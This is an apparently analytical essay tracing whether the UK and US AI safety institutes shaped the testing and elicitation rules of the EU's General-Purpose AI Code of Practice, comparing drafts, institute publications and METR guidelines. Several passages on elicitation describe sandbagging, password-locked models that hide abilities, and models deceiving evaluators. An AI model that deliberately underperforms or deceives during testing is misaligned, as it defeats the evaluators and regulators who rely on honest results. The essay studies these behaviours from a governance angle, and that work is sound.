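# Did the UK and US AI institutes shape the evaluation rules in the EU's general-purpose AI code?

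## The Code, the two institutes and how influence can be tested

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that build general-purpose AI models, the kind that can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Two of its three chapters, Transparency and Copyright, concern every provider of these models. The third, Safety and Security, concerns only the few providers with the most advanced ones. It contains all the rules on testing, so from here on "the Code" means this chapter unless another is named.

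When drafting of the Code began in autumn 2024, the UK and US governments' AI Safety Institutes were already testing advanced models and publishing their methods. Parts of the Code resemble what they published. The drafters may have borrowed from the institutes, or both groups may have drawn on the same experts and company policies, with the drafters filling in the rest from the law they had to implement.

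### What the AI Act already required

Every evaluation rule in the Code is based on Article 55(1)(a) of the Act. Under that provision, quoted here from the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, or deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, such as harm to public health or security that can spread through the many products built on one model. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

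The article contains no testing protocols, so it leaves open how long testers should try, what access they need, and who decides what the state of the art is. To turn it into instructions, the drafters had to look at existing practice, and in 2024 the only organisations with a testing practice were the largest AI companies, a handful of research groups, and the institutes.

The Act's recitals are an explanatory preamble that guides how courts and regulators read the articles. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, providers should evaluate a model, in particular before it first goes on the market, and may do so "through internal or independent external testing". This wording allows internal testing alone, so a rule requiring companies to use outside testers goes further, and the extra requirement needs a separate source.

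*Article 56* directs the AI Office, the Commission body that organised the drafting and now supervises these models, to encourage codes of practice "taking into account international approaches". The European Commission's *Recital 116* repeats the phrase and adds that codes should reflect the state of the art. Neither passage specifies whose approaches count. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis of the first draft by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the safety institutes as one of several groups working on the same problems, alongside the G7's Hiroshima Process, the OECD, international standards bodies and academia. The law therefore allowed the drafters to borrow from the institutes, and arguably encouraged it, but it also allowed them to borrow from any of these other groups.

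### Who wrote the Code, and when

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. IEU Monitoring (2024) reprints the Commission's biographies of them. Working Group 1 covered transparency and copyright. Working Group 2, which matters most here, covered risk assessment, including evaluations. Its chair was Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna, and its vice-chairs were Marta Ziosi, a researcher on AI standards at Oxford, and Alexander Zacherl, a systems designer. Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer, chaired Working Group 3 on technical mitigation, with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar as vice-chairs. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired Working Group 4 on companies' internal governance, with Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel as vice-chairs. The nine people in groups 2 to 4 were responsible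 for the Code, and two of them, Zacherl and Rajkumar, had earlier helped to set up the UK institute.

Besides the nine, the process included a plenary of nearly 1,000 participants from industry, academia and civil society, who could comment in meetings or in writing, according to the European Commission's March 2025 page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The AI Office invited, as observers, public bodies "from all over the world" that work on risk assessment for general-purpose models. The institutes fit that description well, but the page does not list who attended.

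Work on the Code started with a call for participants on 30 July 2024 and a public consultation that drew almost 430 submissions. A kick-off plenary followed on 30 September. The chairs then met the companies at a workshop, which the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced for 23 October. The first draft came out three weeks later, on 14 November. The Commission described it as based on the consultation and the workshop, so it had company input from the start.

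The chairs revised the code quickly. They received 354 written comments on the first draft and released the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Working Group 2 discussed it on 15 January 2025. The chairs had planned the third draft for the week of 17 February but needed until 11 March. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), that version had 16 commitments on safety and security, and participants had until 30 March to comment. The drafters missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 for a finished code by about ten weeks.

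This process makes influence hard to trace. An idea could have entered through a written comment, a workshop, a remark in a meeting or a drafter's own memory. Minutes of the provider workshops went to plenary participants, and the drafts are public, but the drafts show only that the wording changed, and the reasons mostly have to be inferred.

### Who has signed, and what signing does

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one at issue here. Meta is not on the list. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters said they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers, so many of the companies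 that signed may never have to run an evaluation under it.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers must evaluate their models whether or not they sign. Article 55(2) lets a provider rely on a code of practice to show compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for showing compliance.

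In one respect the Code's potential legal weight shrank in 2026. The Act originally allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision that would have given it "general validity within the Union" (the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* shows the old wording beside the new). An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed that option. The reason given in its Recital 41, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, is that codes of practice "have limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. Such a presumption would oblige the regulator to treat a company as compliant unless the regulator could show otherwise. Only harmonised standards confer one, and according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. For now,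 following the Code is therefore the easiest way for a company to argue to the regulator that it complies with the Act, but it does not guarantee that the regulator will agree.

The Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from August 2026 for new models and must wait until August 2027 for models already on the market, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55. The AI Office can now also demand access to a model, though its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan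 (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

### The UK and US institutes

The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had set up earlier that year. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The US Department of Commerce also announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The US institute began work in early 2024, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

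Both institutes tested models with the developers' consent. At Bletchley, leading developers agreed in principle to let governments test their models before release, and in August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covering access before and after release. While the Code was being drafted, neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model. The drafters knew this. In their statement on the final text, they praised the UK institute's success in hiring and noted that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". If the institutes' methods did get into the Code, they are now backed by a regulator with powers that the institutes lacked.

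The two institutes' publications began in February 2024, when the UK institute set out which risks it would test for and with what techniques. In May it published results from tests of five anonymised models and released Inspect, free software for running evaluations. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* followed in October. The US institute's main text was *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, guidelines for developers that it published as a draft in July 2024 and revised in January 2025. Together the institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and they published reports on both in late 2024. In February 2025 the UK institute published principles for testing safeguards, the refusals and filters that stop people from using a model harmfully. The AI Office is a member of the International Network of AI Safety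 Institutes, which launched in November 2024.

| Date | The Code | The institutes |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | | UK and US governments announce their institutes |
| February 2024 | | UK approach to evaluations |
| May 2024 | | UK test results on five models; Inspect |
| July 2024 | Call for participants (30 July) | US misuse-risk guidelines, first draft |
| August 2024 | AI Act enters into force (1 August) | US agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
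| September–October 2024 | Kick-off plenary (30 September); provider workshop (23 October) | UK *Early lessons* |
| November 2024 | First draft (14 November) | Joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet; launch of the International Network |
| December 2024 | Second draft (19 December) | Joint report on o1 |
| January 2025 | Working Group 2 meets on the second draft (15 January) | US guidelines, second draft |
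| February 2025 | | UK safeguard principles; UK institute renamed |
| March 2025 | Third draft (11 March) | |
| June 2025 | | US institute renamed |
| July 2025 | Final text (10 July) | |

The joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out five days after the first draft, so nothing in that draft can derive from it. The UK safeguard principles came out too late to influence the first two drafts, but they could have influenced the third draft and the final text. The relevant date for each provision is therefore that of the draft in which it first appeared. Comparing the institutes' work with the final text alone would make nearly everything they published look like a possible source.

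### Four explanations of a match

If a provision of the Code and an institute's document recommend the same thing, one explanation is transfer, meaning that the drafters took the provision, or a distinctive part of it, from the institute's work. They could have read a published document or heard from institute staff, or a drafter who had worked at an institute could have brought a method developed there.

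Shared experts could also explain why a method appears in both an institute's work and the Code. The field of AI evaluation was small in 2024, and the same few people advised governments, wrote papers and sat on panels. A method they all knew could have reached both places without passing from one to the other. This is harder to distinguish from transfer when a drafter has worked at an institute. It counts as transfer if the institute developed the method, regardless of who brought it to the Code, but not if the method was already known in the field.

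Both texts may also codify company practice. Anthropic published its first policy on testing for dangerous capabilities in September 2023, before either institute existed. The institutes tested leading AI companies' models and talked with their staff, and the Code's drafters held workshops with the same companies. When a rule matches what those companies already do, they are at least as likely to be its source as the institutes.

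The last explanation is that the Code's drafters elaborated on the Act's own text. Adversarial testing, evaluation before release and external testers all appear in Article 55 or Recital 114. Any competent drafter working from that text would have written something about each of them, even without an institute to imitate. This explanation accounts for the Code's choice of topics much better than for its details. A specific number of days or a named type of model access cannot have come from the Act, because the Act contains neither.

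The drafters' own accounts give some support to all four explanations. Their note to the first draft, in the copy held by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer), acknowledges the literature on AI governance, "international approaches", earlier EU codes and the expertise of working group members. The equivalent statement in the third draft, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), includes industry best practice and the experience of providers. The Commission presented the second draft as an attempt to spell out obligations under the Act. More than one explanation can apply even to a single provision. For example, a rule on outside testers might exist because of Recital 114, broadly follow company practice, and contain one clause on access that came from an institute.

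### Five tests, and what they can prove

Political scientists often approach this sort of problem with process tracing, which means working out the causes of a single event from the traces it left. In his *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), Stephen Van Evera named two kinds of test that are useful here. An explanation that fails a hoop test is ruled out, but passing proves little. For example, a suspect who was in another city is cleared, but being in town is not proof of guilt. Passing a smoking-gun test all but confirms an explanation, and failing it weakens the explanation only slightly, since most guilty people are not found holding the gun.

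Whether the institute published first is a hoop test. If a provision was in the Code's first draft and the institute's document came out later, that document is not the source. The institute's unpublished advice still could be, so the test can rule out a document but not the institute. Publishing first is only weak evidence of influence, because a company or a university group may have published even earlier.

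The strongest evidence of influence would be explicit credit. If the drafters named an institute as the source of a provision, there would be little doubt that it influenced that provision. A general reference to the institutes is much weaker evidence, since it shows that the drafters knew of their work but not that they used it.

The more distinctive a shared feature is, the more it needs explaining. If two texts have the same unusual threshold, or the same odd list in the same order, that very probably needs an explanation, while a shared recommendation of "rigorous" testing does not. A feature that looks peculiar to an outsider may be routine among specialists, so judging distinctiveness takes some knowledge of what else was in print at the time.

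A documented route, such as a meeting, an observer's seat or a drafter's former job, makes transfer more believable but is weak evidence by itself. The institutes published their methods online, so drafters could have used them without any contact, and contact does not always lead to borrowing.

The last test is whether the provision could have come from another source. If a company policy, an academic paper or the Act itself matches the provision as well as the institute's document does, we can infer little from the match about which of them the drafters used. This test is the easiest to skip, because someone who compares the Code only with the institutes' publications will find similarities but won't see the competing texts.

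A small calculation shows how differently these findings should count. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of anything. Take just two explanations, transfer and shared experts, treat them as exclusive, and give them even odds at the start. Now a phrase turns up in both texts. Say the chance of seeing it is 0.9 if transfer is true and 0.6 if shared experts are the explanation, since specialists tend to use the same vocabulary. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

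P(transfer | shared phrase) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.60.

The match raises the probability of transfer only from 50% to 60%, even though it looks striking on the page. If the phrase had been so unusual that shared experts would produce it only one time in ten, the probability would have risen to 90%. The test of distinctiveness is meant to capture this difference.

Now suppose we start again from even odds and the drafters explicitly credit the institute. Legal texts rarely name their sources, so the chance of a credit might be only 0.3 even if transfer took place. Without transfer, a credit would be very unlikely, say 0.01. The probability of transfer is then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.01), or about 97%.

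The chance of finding no credit is 0.7 if transfer occurred and 0.99 if it did not. If a search finds none, the probability of transfer is therefore 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.99), or about 41%. This is only weak evidence against transfer, because a search is likely to find no credit in either case.

The two weaker findings can also occur together, when a phrase is shared but not credited. If they are independent under each explanation, their effects multiply and the probability of transfer is about 51%, almost the same as at the start.

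## Where the Code and its drafts name the safety institutes

The drafters of the Code mentioned the institutes several times between November 2024 and July 2025, but mostly in passing, and mostly about something other than how to test a model. The main mentions are these:

| Version | Place | What the drafters wrote about the institutes |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Drafting principle II | Their "standards or metrics" are an example of international approaches |
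| First draft | Conclusion | They are among the groups whose input the drafters need |
| Second draft | Drafting principle 2 | Same wording as in the first draft |
| Second draft | Measure 10.8 | The International Network could be a channel for sharing evaluation tools |
| Third draft | Drafting principle 2 | Same wording again |
| Final text | Measure 2.1 | The International Network could be a source of information about risks |
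| Chairs' statement on the final text | Advice on staffing | The UK institute is a model for recruitment |

### The principle in all three drafts

Each draft begins with a drafting plan that sets out the principles the chairs followed. One principle concerns the instruction in Article 56(1) of the AI Act to take international approaches into account. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) gives examples of such approaches in brackets: "standards or metrics developed by AI Safety Institutes, or standard-setting organisations". The chairs kept those words in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and in the third draft, which Digital Watch reproduces.

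Naming the institutes could be an open admission of influence. Article 56(1) mentions no institution, so the chairs chose the example themselves, and they listed the institutes ahead of the standards bodies. The first draft introduced the list as principles "we propose to follow", while the second and later drafts introduced it as principles "we follow when drafting the Code". Taken literally, the new wording means the chairs had started to take the institutes' standards into account.

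But the principle may also be boilerplate. Without the words in brackets, it paraphrases Article 56(1) and cites the article at the end. Chairs working under a legal instruction need to show they followed it, even if they found nothing abroad they wanted to use. "Standards or metrics" is also an odd description of what the institutes had published by November 2024, which was mostly guidance, test results and software. It better fits what such bodies might produce later.

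The formula reading seems more likely, so the principle is only weak evidence of transfer. Suppose, for illustration, that drafters who borrowed from the institutes would include the principle 90% of the time, and that drafters who borrowed nothing would still include it 70% of the time because of Article 56(1). Starting from even odds, finding the principle raises the probability of transfer only to 56%.

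### The chairs' own list of sources

The first draft's short conclusion lists what the chairs drew on: a preliminary review of best practices, submissions to the public consultation, responses from the provider workshop, international approaches and, "most importantly", the AI Act itself. The international approaches they named were the G7 Code of Conduct, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (promises AI companies made in 2024) and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the 2023 summit. They then added "outputs from relevant government and standard-setting bodies".

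The institutes' publications could only fall under that last heading, which also covers a great many other documents. This list is the closest the chairs came to a bibliography, and the three items they named individually are all political texts. If the chairs had consulted an institute's testing guide while writing the evaluation measures, this would have been a natural place to mention it, although a list this short leaves out a lot.

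Further down, the chairs did name the institutes, along with civil society, academia and industry, as groups whose input they needed to refine the measures. This request for help with later drafts suggests, if anything, that the chairs did not yet have as much input from the institutes as they wanted. It makes it more plausible that the institutes gave unpublished advice on the second and third drafts, and plenary observers could send written comments on every draft. But it is not evidence of where the first draft's evaluation measures came from.

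### The International Network in two roles

The first draft contained a measure on sharing evaluation tools, followed by an open question about which channels and organisations could help companies do this. The chairs answered it in Measure 10.8 of the second draft, which the European Commission published. Companies would make evaluation tools and best practices available to other providers and to outside evaluators. The AI Office could run this exchange or designate another public organisation to do so, such as "the international network of AI Safety Institutes". Until that was arranged, the chairs encouraged companies to use industry organisations, as long as these did not shut out competitors. Under a suggested performance indicator, larger companies would share three new tools with at least five other providers or evaluators.

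The Network had launched only in November, so the chairs were clearly keeping track of the institutes' work. But they gave the Network the job of passing companies' tools on to others, which is nearly the opposite of the institutes' methods entering the Code, the influence at issue here. The second draft also allowed government bodies to act as outside assessors, but it did not name an institute.

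By the final text, the commitment to share tools had shrunk to a recital about the advantages of cooperation, which does not mention the Network. Measure 2.1 names the Network instead, as a possible source of information about risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the final text, a Signatory must always assess four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also list other risks that its model might pose, considering, among other things, relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, or "other initiatives, such as ...". These initiatives count only if the AI Office has endorsed them for this purpose.

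If the Network published a warning about a new danger, and the AI Office had endorsed it as a source, signatories would have to take the warning into account. A company that concluded its model posed the risk would then have to run evaluations for it under Appendix 3, which contains the Code's detailed testing rules. The Network could therefore affect what companies test for, but Measure 2.1 gives it no say in how they test. The AI Office, itself a member of the Network, decides whether signatories must consider the Network's information. This possible future role for the institutes has little to do with whether they shaped the existing testing rules.

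The drafters used the phrase "international approaches" in a similar way. In the final text, they cited Article 56(1) to explain how they chose the four specified risks. Appendix 3 has no equivalent reference and mentions no institute or institute document.

### Sources the drafters did name

The drafters named plenty of outside sources in other parts of the Code, most of all in the measures on security, even though legal texts don't usually have footnotes. A report by RAND, an American research organisation, defines security levels for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The second draft would have committed companies to RAND's level SL3, which the drafters matched to attacks by well-resourced criminals and insiders, and it encouraged SL4 for companies that expected attacks by states. The drafters also listed general cybersecurity standards, including NIST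 800-53, and sometimes cited individual controls by number. NIST houses the US institute, but many mentions of NIST in the draft refer to these ordinary cybersecurity standards and are not evidence of the institute's influence.

The drafters also cited outside sources in other parts of the second draft. They referred and linked to the Institute of Internal Auditors' "Three Lines" model when discussing company governance, and cited a numbered outcome of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments when discussing outside input into release decisions. To explain which risks they had selected, they pointed to documents from the G7, the OECD and a United Nations advisory body, and to the interim International Scientific Report on the safety of advanced AI. They named no such source in the measures on state-of-the-art evaluations, scientific rigour and elicitation (work to draw out a model's full abilities).

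In the first draft, the drafters asked which cybersecurity standards should apply to these models, what scientific rigour should mean in an evaluation, and what the "gold standard" was. In the second draft, they answered the security question with a list of named documents, but answered the question about rigour with several paragraphs of definitions and named no source.

The drafters also had to decide whose judgement would define a good evaluation. In the second draft, they defined state-of-the-art methods as those that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators. In the final text, "best practice" means what the providers of these models accept as best, and the "state of the art" is the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond that. Institute staff are AI safety researchers, so these definitions do not exclude them. But the drafting principle had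 mentioned standards and metrics from the institutes, and when the drafters needed a standard here, they relied on researchers in general and then on the providers.

### How much the missing citations prove

Legal drafting style partly explains the omission. A code that tells companies to follow a particular document from 2024 will soon be out of date, and if the publisher revises that document, the companies' obligations could change without any EU decision. The chairs worried about this, and another of their drafting principles was that the Code should refer to sources that would keep up with the technology, such as incident databases and AI Office guidance. This is a good reason not to name a specific institute report, but a weaker reason not to name the institutes, because the drafters named the Network in Measure 2.1 as a source of up-to-date information.

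Legal style also does not explain why two of the second draft's explanatory boxes don't mention an institute, since the drafters used these boxes to give their reasons for changes in plain language. In the box on the evaluation measures, they wrote that most of the changes responded to requests to clarify terms such as "scientific rigour". In the box on risk identification and analysis, they said that they wanted to stay close to existing risk management standards. An institute could have made some of the requests for clarification, but the box does not identify who made them.

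In their statement on the final text, which is also not legal drafting, the chairs praised the UK institute for its head-hunting team, its recruiting trips to California, its unusually high pay for a government body and its fast hiring. They warned that without similar changes, talented people would join the UK institute instead of the AI Office. They did not mention its test methods, but they were writing to tell the Commission what to do next and had little reason to discuss where the Code's rules had come from.

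On its own, the final text makes RAND look like a minor reference, although the third draft still required companies to meet at least SL3 on RAND's scale "or equivalent". In the final text, each company defines its own security goal, which must cover attackers comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The glossary gives these figures without crediting anyone. Measure 7.3 names RAND's report only as an example of guidance that a company can compare its security with. An institute's contribution could have become less visible in the same way, so the drafts are a better place to look for credits than the final text.

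The drafts do contain credits, but the comparison with RAND is not entirely fair to the institutes. RAND's report defines numbered security levels, so a drafter can write "SL3" instead of a long explanation. The institutes had published no similar scale for the quality of an evaluation, so even a drafter who had learned a lot from them would have had no convenient label to cite. This is probably the best explanation for the contrast. Different authorship may also have mattered, since Working Group 3 handled security and Working Group 2 handled evaluation. Reluctance to name a foreign government's work is a less convincing explanation, because the drafters were willing to cite NIST.

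The RAND citation changes the earlier calculation about missing credits, which assumed only a 30% chance that the drafters would credit a source they had borrowed from. They named sources more often than that suggests, so 50% may be a fairer guess, at least for the drafts. If the chance of a credit without borrowing stays at 1%, finding no credit gives a probability of borrowing of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.99), or about 34%, down from 41%. The missing citations are therefore somewhat stronger evidence against borrowing than they first seemed, but a close enough match in the details of a provision could still outweigh them.

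## Drawing out a model's full abilities during testing

The drafters rewrote the rule on elicitation in every version of the Code, so there is plenty of wording to compare with what the institutes had published.

### Why a weak test setup gives a low score

A model's test score depends partly on how testers run the test. When testers check whether a model can break into a computer, asking it once may produce only a vague description of the steps. The model may get in if they connect it to a command line, feed the result of each command back to it and let it retry after a failure. Testers call the software that makes this possible scaffolding. They can also reword their instructions (prompt engineering), train the model a little more on similar tasks (fine-tuning), or give it more computing time for each answer.

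Techniques for drawing out a model's abilities can improve test results as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power, according to the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. A company that tests without them could judge a model harmless and release it, and users could then discover harmful abilities that the test missed.

Even allowing more attempts makes a large difference. If a model solves a task in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in 12 attempts is

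1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 72%.

When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on hacking challenges, it counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of company practice. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 12. The 72% figure may be a better guide to the danger, because a real attacker can also keep trying and usually knows when an attempt has worked.

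Testers will also overstate a model's abilities if they adjust their prompts and tools on the same tasks they later score. They normally avoid this by making the adjustments on one set of tasks and keeping another for the final test.

The harder problem is knowing when testers have done enough to draw out a model's abilities. *Declare and Justify*, a paper from November 2024, lists adequate elicitation among the assumptions behind evaluations that testers often cannot justify. It argues that regulation should require a company to halt development if it cannot justify these assumptions. The Code's drafters did not go that far, but they tried to define how much effort a company must put into elicitation.

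### How the rule changed between drafts

The rule began as a single sentence in Sub-Measure 10.4 of the European Commission's first draft, which called for a "best-in-class level of capability elicitation" to "fully elicit" what a model can do. It gave fine-tuning, prompt engineering, scaffolding, and computing and engineering budgets as examples, and did not mention attackers. Under the next two sub-measures, companies would test a model both in a system like those in which people would foreseeably use it and in one that brought out its "maximum potential to pose systemic risks". Their tests would also reflect the full variety of the model's planned use, including different European languages.

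Five weeks later, the drafters had expanded 10.4 to four paragraphs and two numerical targets. The European Commission's second draft would require companies to "match the realistic elicitation capabilities of potential misuse actors". Companies would also try to prevent sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could. The drafters defined the state of the art as the best combination of techniques known for that model or comparable ones, including techniques known only inside the company. They also added to the list of techniques, mentioning, for example, helpful-only models, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests.

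The targets for elicitation effort were the most unusual part. For the most severe risks, companies would roughly match the elicitation effort they spent on their leading non-safety research projects. A suggested indicator put this at 75% of the engineering hours spent on the largest non-safety project, and at 33% for lower risk tiers. If that project took 40,000 hours, the targets would be 30,000 and 13,200 hours. It isn't clear whether the drafters meant those hours for each evaluation or for all of them combined. A company running ten evaluations could need ten times as many hours under the first reading.

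The targets were gone by March 2025. In the third draft, on Digital Watch, the drafters explained that counting hours "seemed inappropriate for the size and organisational structure" of many providers and "would not be sufficient either". Both objections seem fair. Hours measure a company's effort, and a team can work for many hours without finding the prompt that works.

The third draft also set two aims that could conflict. Companies were to find the upper limit of a model's current and reasonably foreseeable capabilities. They were also to match what realistic misuse actors could do, and the drafters noted that some of these actors "might not be able to fully elicit the model". Finding the upper limit calls for every available technique, which is much more than a company would need to match an attacker who is a beginner.

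The drafters mostly resolved this in Appendix 3.2 of the final text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. A Signatory must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The elicitation must at least match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario. It must also at least match the model's expected use, for example by giving the model equivalent tools. When assessing expected use, the Signatory must consider the products it is planning, as well as products built on similar models if it knows about them and cannot exclude a similar use of its own model.

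Matching misuse actors is now a minimum, so a weak attacker no longer lowers the standard, but a strong one could raise it. A government that had stolen a model, for example, might have more computing power and patience than most researchers. A recital in the final text still accepts less advanced methods if they can conclusively rule out the risk. The appendix also applies only to the full risk assessment, which companies must complete before release and repeat after certain changes, and not to the lighter tests they run during development.

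### What the institutes had published by each date

The UK institute's first account of its methods gave the drafters little guidance on drawing out a model's full abilities. In its approach to evaluations of 9 February 2024, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described four kinds of test but set no standard for elicitation. It kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and wrote that the field had "virtually no established standards of best practice".

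The AI Security Institute published its first test results on 20 May in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024). It had run the tests in April on models already available to the public, according to its *Our fourth progress report* (2024). The tests covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous agents and safeguards. The May publication reported the institute's findings but did not advise developers on how to test.

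*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's October 2024 text, is much more useful for a comparison. It describes five ways of drawing out a model's abilities: prompt engineering, adjusting the model's settings, fine-tuning, breaking its safeguards, and scaffolding. Three of the five are also in the first draft of the Code, which came out the following month, but anyone who tested models in 2024 would have named those three.

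Two other passages are closer to the Code's second draft. The institute planned "more specialized elicitation if concerns include motivated and well-resourced malicious actors". It also wanted evaluations to simulate the relevant actor realistically. If the worry was an inexperienced person, testers should write prompts as such a person would, perhaps by copying them from recorded conversations. The actor could therefore call for less effort as well as more, much as in the Code's third draft. The institute presented these ideas as its current thinking, not as firm recommendations, and admitted it was far from reaching the "ceiling" that a well-motivated actor could achieve.

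The US institute asked developers more directly to compare testers with attackers. It released the first draft of its misuse guidelines, NIST AI 800-1, on 26 July 2024 and took comments until 9 September, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). In that draft, NIST asked developers to test systems that were "reasonably optimized for performance on the evaluation task". It then asked them to look for "a gap between the effort applied to optimize system performance during testing" and the effort a threat actor could make, and to account for the uncertainty any gap introduced. For red teams, groups that try to misuse a model as an attacker would, NIST asked developers to compare the team's expertise, resources and time with the attacker's, and to consider giving the team extra help to make up the difference.

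This is the closest wording to the Code's misuse-actor floor that either institute published before the second draft. The US guidelines let a company test with modest effort as long as it allowed for the gap when interpreting the result, but the Code requires the company to close the gap. The Code's nearest equivalent to the US approach is another measure in the second draft, which called for a safety margin to cover possible under-elicitation.

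In January 2025, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) gave developers a plainer instruction: "Maximize model performance on evaluation tasks" by adjusting prompts, scaffolding or fine-tuning. It kept the advice about the gap and also recommended testing a model once it was part of a downstream system, which resembles the Code's expected-use floor. This version can't be the source of either floor, because the Code's first draft already had the tests in realistic systems and its second draft already had the comparison with misuse actors. It could still have influenced the Code's third draft or final text.

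The revised US guidelines also contain a good objection to the Code's approach. NIST warned that organisations may be unable to simulate an attacker's resources, time or specialist knowledge, and that realistic attempts can be dangerous or unethical. Appendix 3.2 requires companies to match the attackers' skill at elicitation but does not explain how they would know whether they had done so.

The UK AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol looks even more like the Code. It discusses how malicious actors differ in technical skill, expertise and computing resources, and how elicitation experiments can model those differences. The institute has added a note about its change of name to older posts. This post has no such note, so it almost certainly dates from after the change on 14 February 2025. By then the misuse-actor rule had been in the Code's drafts for about two months, so any borrowing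 between these passages was by the institute.

### METR's guidelines and the companies' policies

METR, a nonprofit research group that tests models for dangerous capabilities, published advice on elicitation before either institute did. Its guidelines came out on 15 March 2024, four months before the US institute's draft, and are far more practical than anything the institutes had published by the time of the code's second draft.

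METR (2024) recommends starting with basic fine-tuning and the best available tools. Testers then run the model on practice tasks and sort its failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have little to do with ability. A bug may cut off the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds. Testers fix the problem, or simply count the attempt as a success.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, for example when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Testers try to improve these during practice, but any that remain in the final test count as failures.
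- Tradeoffs have a fix that works for one task but may cause trouble on others. Testers can treat them as spurious, or fix the most important ones in practice and let the rest count.

METR recommends that testers declare at the end that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to do so. The second team's attempt is a better check than counting engineering hours, since it tests whether the first team missed anything. But METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

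One detail of the Code is closer to METR's guidelines than to the institutes' work. In the second draft, the drafters wanted evaluators to have enough staff and engineering time to find "software bugs or model refusals" that might artificially lower the results. Bugs and refusals are among METR's main examples of spurious failures. The drafters kept the clause in the final text but moved it to Appendix 3.4. METR also asked testers to confirm that their safety margin was large enough to cover what further elicitation might reveal.

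The Code's drafters had a somewhat different concern about sandbagging from METR and the UK institute. METR worried that someone might alter a model to fail a particular evaluation, and suggested trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The UK institute was similarly concerned that people might manipulate systems to fail. The drafters were more concerned with a model that underperforms strategically without anyone tampering with it.

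METR had contact with both institutes, which makes it harder to treat their texts as independent. The UK's AI Safety Institute acknowledged that METR helped it prepare demonstrations for the Bletchley summit. METR also responded to the first US draft and, according to a summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur, suggested expanding the guidance on elicitation. The revised draft contained a more direct instruction on elicitation. METR may be partly responsible for that change, but the US institute received comments from more than 70 experts, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), and others could have asked for the same thing.

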